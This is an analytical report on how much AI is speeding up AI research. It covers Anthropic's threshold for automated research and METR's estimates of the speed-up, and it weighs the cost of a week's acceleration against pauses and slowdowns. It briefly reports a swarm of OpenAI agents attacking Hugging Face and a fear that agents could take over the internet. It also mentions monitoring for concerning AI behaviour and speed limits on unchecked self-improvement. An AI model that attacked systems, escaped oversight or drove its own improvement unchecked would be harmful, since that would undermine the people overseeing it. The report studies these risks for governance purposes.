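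Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not commit the company to stop. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the preparations Anthropic plans to have made by then, which include making its models harder to steal and closely monitoring its own AI development. Under this monitoring, which the policy calls "eyes on everything", Anthropic intends to record critical development work and use AI to look for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

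### Growth that the test leaves out

Kwa objected in July that a test requiring AI's contribution alone to double the pace of research can remain unmet even when research has sped up much more than twofold. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI's help doubles the pace only when researcher uplift reaches about 3.5, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. Laboratories also keep buying chips, and if their computing power grew eightfold over two years, that alone would multiply research output by 8^0.45, or about 2.5. Combined with AI's twofold contribution, output would be 5.1 times as high by the time the test was met.

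The calculation is correct, but the factor of 5.1 isn't comparable with a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Computing power was already growing quickly before AI helped much, and the old pace depended on that growth. Some of the fivefold increase would only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Anthropic's current wording also weakens the objection. Kwa was responding to its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, where the company looked for a doubling that was itself "AI-attributable". Under the policy in force since July, automation need only account for a substantial part of the doubling. In METR's October estimates, overall progress ran about twice as fast, but AI's help alone made it only 1.7 times as fast. A laboratory with these figures would fail a test of AI's contribution alone but could pass the newer one. However, Anthropic's summary in September still referred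 to an "AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

Kwa's concern still applies if chips, staff or a new training method double the pace with little help from AI. The time left for safety research would shrink just as quickly, but a threshold for automated research would not apply. There is a case for leaving such accelerations out, because the threshold is meant to warn that AI may soon speed up its own development, not to judge whether progress in general is too fast.

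### A brief doubling and a lasting one

The same speed-up factor can change the date of a milestone by very different amounts. The table is for a milestone that is five years away and an acceleration that starts now. Its figures are this report's own arithmetic.

| Acceleration | Time saved, no outside growth | Time saved, capacity doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold for three months | 3 months | 3 days |
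| Twofold for a year | 12 months | 17 days |
| Fivefold for three months | 12 months | 13 days |
| Twofold until the milestone | 30 months | 11 months |

A lasting doubling gains ten times as much time as a three-month burst in the first column, and more than a hundred times as much in the second, where outside growth erodes an early gain. Anthropic's definition excludes the shortest bursts, since a laboratory that doubled its pace for three months and then returned to its original pace would make only 15 months' progress in the year. OpenAI's Critical level can apply after several months, but it requires a fivefold pace. Without outside growth, three months at that pace gains as much time as a year at double the pace.

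A sustained doubling is also stronger evidence of AI's contribution than a brief one, which could more easily come from a single good idea. Cotra points out that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI's help therefore has to keep growing to hold the pace at double, unless computing power grows faster too. She estimates that a laboratory needs researcher uplift of roughly 4 to 9 to double its progress at first, and perhaps 10 after several months.

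She notes that an uplift of 10 is close to the factor of 12 from polls of Anthropic's staff, which METR gave very little weight. But she considers much higher or lower values plausible.

Waiting to see whether a doubling lasts means recognizing it late. After a full year at twice the old pace, a laboratory is already a year ahead of where it would have been, and the data arrive later still. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. This delay is the best argument for letting the company act on what it expects, although outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a measurement.

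### Who does the measuring

Each company decides whether it has crossed its own thresholds. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and judged that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusions about automated research. The reviewers criticised the staff survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. They also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By August the company had revised this threshold, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

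METR's later investigation was a much stronger but still limited check. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. thezvi adds that METR's full report was about 100 pages long before redactions, and that Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it considered it too sensitive.

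Independent evaluators still have to use judgement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine them. Even the benchmark data can support opposite verdicts on whether Anthropic has doubled its pace, since METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for why including all developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

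Anthropic's determination of 10 November is harder to check than METR's estimate. Anthropic based it on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", without saying which models, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. That risk is real, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't publish the size of the acceleration it expects. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

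A company has a reason not to declare that it has met a threshold, since doing so brings extra duties and scrutiny. But a company that sells shares can be sued if it leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, which may help explain why this determination appeared in a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

### Lower marks

The time saved rises gradually with the speed-up, with no jump at a factor of two. If two years of progress remain at the old pace, a lasting speed-up of 1.5 times saves eight months, two thirds of the 12 months saved by a lasting doubling (own arithmetic, without outside growth).

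In an online discussion of capability levels, one participant proposed a test that would be met if AI doubled the speed of the work that people would otherwise do, or if overall AI progress became more than 1.5 times as fast, perhaps for any reason. The proposal was a response to problems with measuring labour alone. Laboratories use AI to generate training data and grade answers, and they might be unable to train a reasoning model any other way, however fast their staff worked. If that counts as labour, AI passed a twofold test years ago. If it doesn't, a model that is mediocre at researchers' ordinary tasks but extremely good at producing training exercises could set off very fast progress while meeting only the second condition.

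Anthropic would have passed a mark of 1.5 by September, when it estimated its acceleration at 1.5 or more, seven weeks before it declared the twofold threshold met. The warning could be longer in other cases. On Kokotajlo's August medians, AI's contribution to the pace doubles about every eight months, so a mark of 1.5 comes about eight months before a mark of 2. A mark of 1.3 comes about 14 months before a mark of 2 and is about the lowest that a year of data like METR's could reliably detect (own arithmetic).

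Lower thresholds produce more false alarms. If acceleration from any cause counted, the acceleration of 2024 would easily have passed 1.5, although AI did little of the research behind it. Counting it would be a mistake in a test for self-improvement, but not in a test of how quickly the remaining time is shrinking. A company could use both tests, investigating when acceleration from any cause reaches 1.5 and acting when AI's own contribution reaches a higher threshold.

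### Four speed-ups compared

The final table measures each speed-up against the baseline for that yardstick. Where a threshold requires that AI's help caused the speed-up, the table assumes it did. The forecast row assumes a lasting speed-up, two years left and no outside growth. The figures and ratings are this report's own.

| Yardstick | 0.3% | 5% | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares among 20,000 contributors | 60 people: very large for one person | 1,000 people: hard to believe of one person | 4,000 people: the scale of a whole industry's tools | 20,000 people: as much as the entire field |
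| Shift as a share of Kokotajlo's 18-month revision | 2 days, 0.4%: negligible | 5 weeks, 6%: small | 4 months, 22%: moderate | 12 months, 67%: large |
| Share of the 2024 acceleration | 0.3%: negligible | 6%: small | 22%: moderate | 111%: larger |
| Detectable in a year of data like METR's | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| OpenAI's High level (April 2025) | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Proposed mark of 1.5 | No | No | No | Yes |
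| Google DeepMind's acceleration level (September 2025) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's doubled pace | No | No | No | Yes, if it lasts and seems likely to grow |
| OpenAI's Critical level, by pace (April 2025) | No | No | No | No |

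## Weighing the cost of a week

If powerful AI arrives a week early, the world loses a week of research on how to control it and a week for governments, companies and the public to prepare. It also gets the benefits of AI a week sooner and spends one week less exposed to any dangers that AI would remove.

### Safety research that also speeds up AI

In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Christiano proposed a simple model for safety researchers who worry that their work also makes AI more capable. It has three factors:

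- A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He used 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He used 10.

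Multiplying the three gives the cost of the acceleration as a fraction of the value of the safety work.

Suppose safety researchers make up 10% of the field. In one month they produce a month's worth of safety progress and, as a side effect, 10% × 10%, or 1%, of a month's progress in capabilities, which is about seven hours. With C at 10, the harm from those seven hours cancels three days of safety progress, or a tenth of the month's benefit. If safety researchers make up only 1% of the field, the harm cancels 1% of the benefit.

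C is so high because acceleration leaves less time for every kind of preparation, including safety research. If safety research is one of ten equally useful kinds, losing a month of all ten is ten times as bad as losing a month of safety research alone. Christiano considered 10 a reasonable, conservative figure for 2023. He thought C had been much lower in earlier years, when there was little useful preparation to lose, and that it would rise as the wider world responded to AI. If C is 10, a week of acceleration cancels out ten weeks of work by the whole safety field. The few days of acceleration he attributed to his own work at OpenAI would cancel out one to two months of the field's work, or less if C was well below 10 at the time (own arithmetic).

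The range of 1% to 10% is probably too wide, because A and C are connected. A narrow definition of safety research, as 1% of the field, also covers a smaller part of all useful preparation, so C should be higher. If C were 100 under the narrow definition, the estimate would be 10% under both definitions (own arithmetic).

Christiano thought the true loss was about 1%. The simple model assumes that only capabilities research shortens timelines, but he thought it accounted for less than 30% of the total. He also guessed that if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics to avoid risky ones, the damage would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all their work by 30%. Even a 30% loss of output would outweigh a 10% loss from a side effect.

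He saw B as the most important point of disagreement. His impression was that the broader safety community would put B at about 100%, and at more like 1,000% for the work it considers good alignment research. The table, calculated for this report, shows the cost as a share of the value of the safety work when C is 10.

| Acceleration relative to direct capabilities work (B) | Safety researchers are 1% of the field | Safety researchers are 10% of the field |
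|---|---|---|
| 10% (Christiano) | 1% | 10% |
| 100% (critics) | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% (critics, for good alignment work) | 100% | 1,000% |

Christiano agreed that the side effect would be worth thinking about if B were 100%, and would be a major consideration in choosing projects if B were 1,000%.

A value above 100% means that safety researchers speed up AI more by accident than other researchers do on purpose. This can happen when a safety technique removes an obstacle to selling AI, as Habryka argued RLHF had done. Such a value is hard to believe as an average for a large group. If each safety researcher contributed ten times as much to capabilities as a non-safety researcher, safety researchers would account for 53% of all capabilities research if they were 10% of the field, and 9% if they were 1% (own arithmetic). The critics' highest value is therefore most plausible for a few projects,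 which deserve separate estimates.

Christiano suspected that many critics had a different objection, which was that the research doesn't make AI safer. On that view, the research has no benefit to weigh against the harm from speeding up AI, so agreeing on B won't settle the argument.

### Work that takes calendar time

The model also assumes that extra safety research can make up for lost time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, rejects this in *a note about differential technological development*. He argues that alignment depends on serial time, the calendar time needed when each step must wait for the one before. In his toy example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many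 people help. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if that research also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

In this example the field has a year to spare, so it can lose up to a year and still finish in time, but any further delay makes it too late. When AGI's arrival date is uncertain, the risk of finishing too late rises gradually with each delay. If AGI has a 5% chance per year of arriving around the time the work is due to finish, losing a week lowers the chance of finishing in time by about 0.1 percentage points (own arithmetic).

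Christiano disagreed that alignment progress is serial while capabilities progress is parallel, and wrote that Soares hadn't really presented any evidence or argument. That is somewhat harsh, since Soares drew on the history of mathematics and physics. But one commenter on Soares's post pointed out that theoretical work is almost uniquely serial, and that engineering can go much faster with more people, as it has in wartime. Another replied that alignment was far from a well-specified engineering problem, because nobody knew how to solve it even in principle. A third asked whether building AGI has serial steps too. If it does, safety researchers who advance only the parallel part of capabilities barely change when AGI arrives.

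Help from AI may weaken the argument. One commenter hoped that people could use aligned AI to help align slightly more capable systems, then repeat the process with those systems. AI systems doing research might also think faster than people and fit 25 years of serial thought into much less calendar time. But most of this help would come only once AI is very capable, so the last weeks before a dangerous milestone would be especially valuable.

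### Early weeks and late weeks

Christiano's defence of his work on RLHF depends on the claim that a week of delay in 2018 would have allowed little extra safety work. He expects safety investment to grow as the danger gets closer, and safety research to become more useful once people can study systems like the dangerous ones. He thinks most of the safety community's work is at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe.

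This led him to a break-even case. Suppose a speed-up costs the world one year now, but slower progress later gives back half a year. If later years are twice as valuable, the speed-up does no net harm. More generally, if a share p of an early gain lasts, the world loses one year now and regains 1 − p years later, so it breaks even when

value of a late year ÷ value of an early year = 1/(1 − p)

If 75% of the gain from an early speed-up lasts, late years must be four times as valuable as early ones to make up for it. If 90% lasts, they must be ten times as valuable, and if all of it lasts, no ratio is high enough (own arithmetic). If Christiano's guess that late work is worth ten times as much is right, even an early speed-up that mostly lasts would be acceptable, but the evidence on how much lasts is weak.

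The calculation assumes that the lost year is an early one, when AI is weak and safety work is less useful. This is right if safety work responds to what AI can do. But if it grows with time instead, as students graduate and governments slowly hire experts, faster AI progress removes the last and most productive year. If the field's output grows by 20% a year over five years, the first year contributes 13% of the total and the last contributes 28%, so losing the last year removes about twice as much work (own arithmetic).

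By 2023 Christiano thought that faster AI progress had become harmful on balance around GPT-3. Conjecture placed the turning point earlier, around GPT-2. Christiano added that he might later decide he was wrong about 2023 if really good safety work turned out to have started only once researchers could study the risks in real systems.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about early delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Amodei isn't a disinterested judge, since Anthropic gained from moving quickly in the years when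 he thinks delay would have been nearly worthless. But Christiano, who wasn't running an AI company, reached much the same view.

A commenter on Soares' post felt that each doubling of the run-up to superintelligence could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future. He meant the period from when people understand roughly what will lead to AGI until AI is far beyond human ability. If the run-up lasts four years, shortening it by a week loses 0.0035% to 0.007% of the future. If it lasts one year, the loss is four times as large, 0.014% to 0.028% (own arithmetic). Another participant expected no such run-up, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it consisted of.

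### A higher bar, and many small pushes

Conjecture argued that anyone advancing capabilities for the sake of safety should have an overwhelming case for doing so, not just a favourable estimate, much as we would demand overwhelming reasons for stealing. Capabilities work brings investment, papers and prestige, so people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it. Any group can also go ahead without the others' agreement, so such work will happen more often than it should.

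Shah replied that he had seen different incentives among alignment researchers, including discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity and social pressure to work on safety. He also wanted people to argue that an acceleration was harmful on balance before they raised the burden of proof.

When the people making the estimate benefit from the answer, it is reasonable to set a higher bar, such as requiring safety work to do at least five times as much good as harm. Safety work would easily meet that bar using Christiano's values. With B at 100%, it would meet the bar if safety researchers were 1% of the field but not if they were 10% (own arithmetic).

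Christiano was much less worried about the side effects of safety research than about people who deliberately advance AI to make it safer or to give cautious people more influence over it. In 2023 he thought OpenAI was probably bad for existential safety on balance. He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, because its effect on the pace of AI progress was smaller and its claim to be safer was more credible, but he had "significant unease" about the plan and wouldn't have taken part himself.

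Conjecture warns that small accelerations add up. If every week is worth the same, the warning doesn't change a case-by-case estimate, because a hundred projects that each do more good than harm also do more good than harm together. The warning matters if weeks become more valuable as fewer remain. Suppose 100 projects each bring superintelligence forward by three days. On the commenter's scale, the harm from losing all 300 days is 12% greater than 100 times the harm from losing three days if four years are left, and more than 100% greater if one year is left (own arithmetic).

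Small pushes are hardest to judge when there is a deadline, as in Soares' example. If there is a year to spare and each push shortens timelines by three days, the first 121 pushes do no harm, and the next one uses up the last of the slack. The people working on each earlier project could truthfully have said that it was harmless on its own.

The defence that others would soon have done the same work can also fail when many people use it. If three laboratories would all find a method within a week of one another, each can say it moved the date by no more than a week. But if all three held back, the field might wait a year. Their separate effects add up to at most three weeks, far less than the delay they could cause together (own arithmetic).

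### The case for arriving sooner

Delay also has downsides. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, about 1.15 million people, or 0.014% of those now alive, would die during a week of delay. For people now alive, the delay would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.014 percentage points (own arithmetic). If we read the commenter's percentages as chances of survival, his range for how much a lost week lowers that chance starts at 0.014 points with one year left and is entirely below 0.014 points with four years left.

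This is an extreme case in favour of speed, since no technology would end all deaths at once. If AI prevented a tenth of them at first, the threshold would fall to 0.0014 percentage points, and a week of delay would be worth it even with four years left. Counting future generations also favours caution, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a week's delay would barely affect them.

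One reader of Conjecture's post asked what follows if a world without AGI has a more than 11% chance of ending in catastrophe, through nuclear war, terrorism or engineered diseases. If an 11% risk were spread evenly over 50 years, a week's delay would add about 0.004 percentage points to the risk (own arithmetic). Delay would add this risk only if AI removed the danger, and AI could also make biological weapons easier to build.

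*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a more detailed comparison of worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Assuming that AI doesn't take over, it estimates that the future is 30–50% more valuable with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date, and 55–90% more valuable than with the 2045 date. Early automation carries a greater risk that a handful of people seize most of the power. Late automation gives authoritarian governments such as China's more influence, and adds years in which a pandemic or a war between great powers could happen first.

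If these differences built up evenly, each week of delay between 2027 and 2035 would raise the value of the future by 0.07–0.12% of its 2027 level, and each week after 2035 would lower it by 0.07–0.09% of its 2035 level (own arithmetic). Forethought also expects a lower risk of AI takeover with longer timelines, which makes delay look better than it does in these figures.

Forethought describes its note as rough, so the figures are tentative. They also compare worlds where AI arrives at different times, which isn't the same as measuring the effect of a delay. Forethought expects late AI to improve more gradually, partly because AI would come late only if progress were harder. Postponing a training run doesn't make progress harder, so a deliberate delay might bring only part of the advantage of late AI.

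### What an extra year would take

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He believed people could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and if they used that time to advance alignment.

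The conversion from earlier sections shows how strong such a slowdown would have to be. If a milestone is T years away at the present pace, delaying it by E years requires cutting the pace to T/(T + E) of what it would have been. With two years left, a one-year delay requires cutting the pace to two thirds, and a two-year delay requires cutting it to half. If research capacity doubles every year for outside reasons, the slowdown must be much stronger, because the field keeps gaining chips and people during the extra time. The pace must then fall to (2^T − 1)/(2^(T+E) − 1) of what it would have been.

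The table covers a slowdown that starts now and lasts until the milestone. It gives the required pace as a share of what the pace would otherwise be at each date (own arithmetic).

| Time left | One extra year, no outside growth | Two extra years, no outside growth | One extra year, capacity doubles yearly | Two extra years, capacity doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 20% | 23% | 9% |
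| 1 year | 50% | 33% | 33% | 14% |
| 2 years | 67% | 50% | 43% | 20% |
| 5 years | 83% | 71% | 49% | 24% |

The longer companies wait to slow down, the more they have to slow down to gain the same amount of time. If two years remain, they can gain one more year by cutting the pace by a third, but if they wait a year first, they have to halve it.

Amodei promised that progress would still seem fast, which is plausible if the slowdown adds one year. By our own arithmetic, if two years remain and there is no outside growth, adding one year means running at two thirds of the present pace. METR estimates that Anthropic is moving at about twice its old pace, so it would still be about a third faster than before. Adding two years would return it to the old pace. If the critical level is the swarm he expects within 6 to 12 months, the slowdown would have to be much larger. To add one or two years,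 companies would have to run at between a fifth and half of the present pace, even without outside growth.

The extra time has value only if people use it well. Amodei wants companies to spend it on better operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needs to pace the development of frontier AI.

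### Pauses at single companies

Companies have so far slowed down by weeks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training its next Claude model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Anthropic says it will use the time to improve security and alignment, and it wants other companies to do the same.

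A two-week pause at one company normally delays the frontier by less than two weeks, because its competitors keep working. If the company was one week ahead of its closest rival, the rival reaches the next milestone one week after the company would have, so the pause delays the frontier by at most a week. If the rival was already ahead, the pause may barely delay the frontier. The pause can also slow rivals a little if they rely on the company's ideas.

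The company itself may also lose less than two weeks of work. If it stops only one kind of training, its staff can still plan experiments, fix software and use the idle chips for other research. Even a full two-week loss can delay later milestones by less than two weeks. If capacity doubles every year for reasons the pause doesn't affect, losing two weeks of work today delays a milestone two years away by only three and a half days (own arithmetic).

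A delay could last longer if it became a rule that everyone followed. Anthropic's second measure is a first attempt at such a rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it in research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer far too small. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to drive its own improvement. Even if each wait stopped all research for 14 days, the six waits would add only 84 days, less than a quarter of the extra year Amodei wanted.

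In practice the waits would add much less, because Anthropic can keep working with the previous model. If each new model makes research 25% faster than the last, a two-week wait delays research by 2.8 days, or 17 days over six generations. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the six waits delay it by 42 days (own arithmetic). The rule slows a company most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei most wants a limit, but even then 14 days is too short to have much effect.

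Häggström had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop. He took Amodei to be suggesting 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer to what Amodei meant. If two years remain at 90, slowing to 50 adds about 19 months, which is within the range Amodei asked for in September. Slowing to 85 adds 43 days, almost exactly the six weeks by which Anthropic postponed its next model. Both figures are this report's own arithmetic and leave out outside growth.

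Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He concedes that a company trying to lead on safety also accelerates the field by being ahead. Instead, he proposes legislation that would include independent evaluators working inside the companies and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors unchecked.

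thezvi responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the objection about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that China doesn't join. He also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build AI safely. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

Companies that agree to slow down also need a way to check on one another, since each would gain by quietly going faster. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. According to thezvi, neither has fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.
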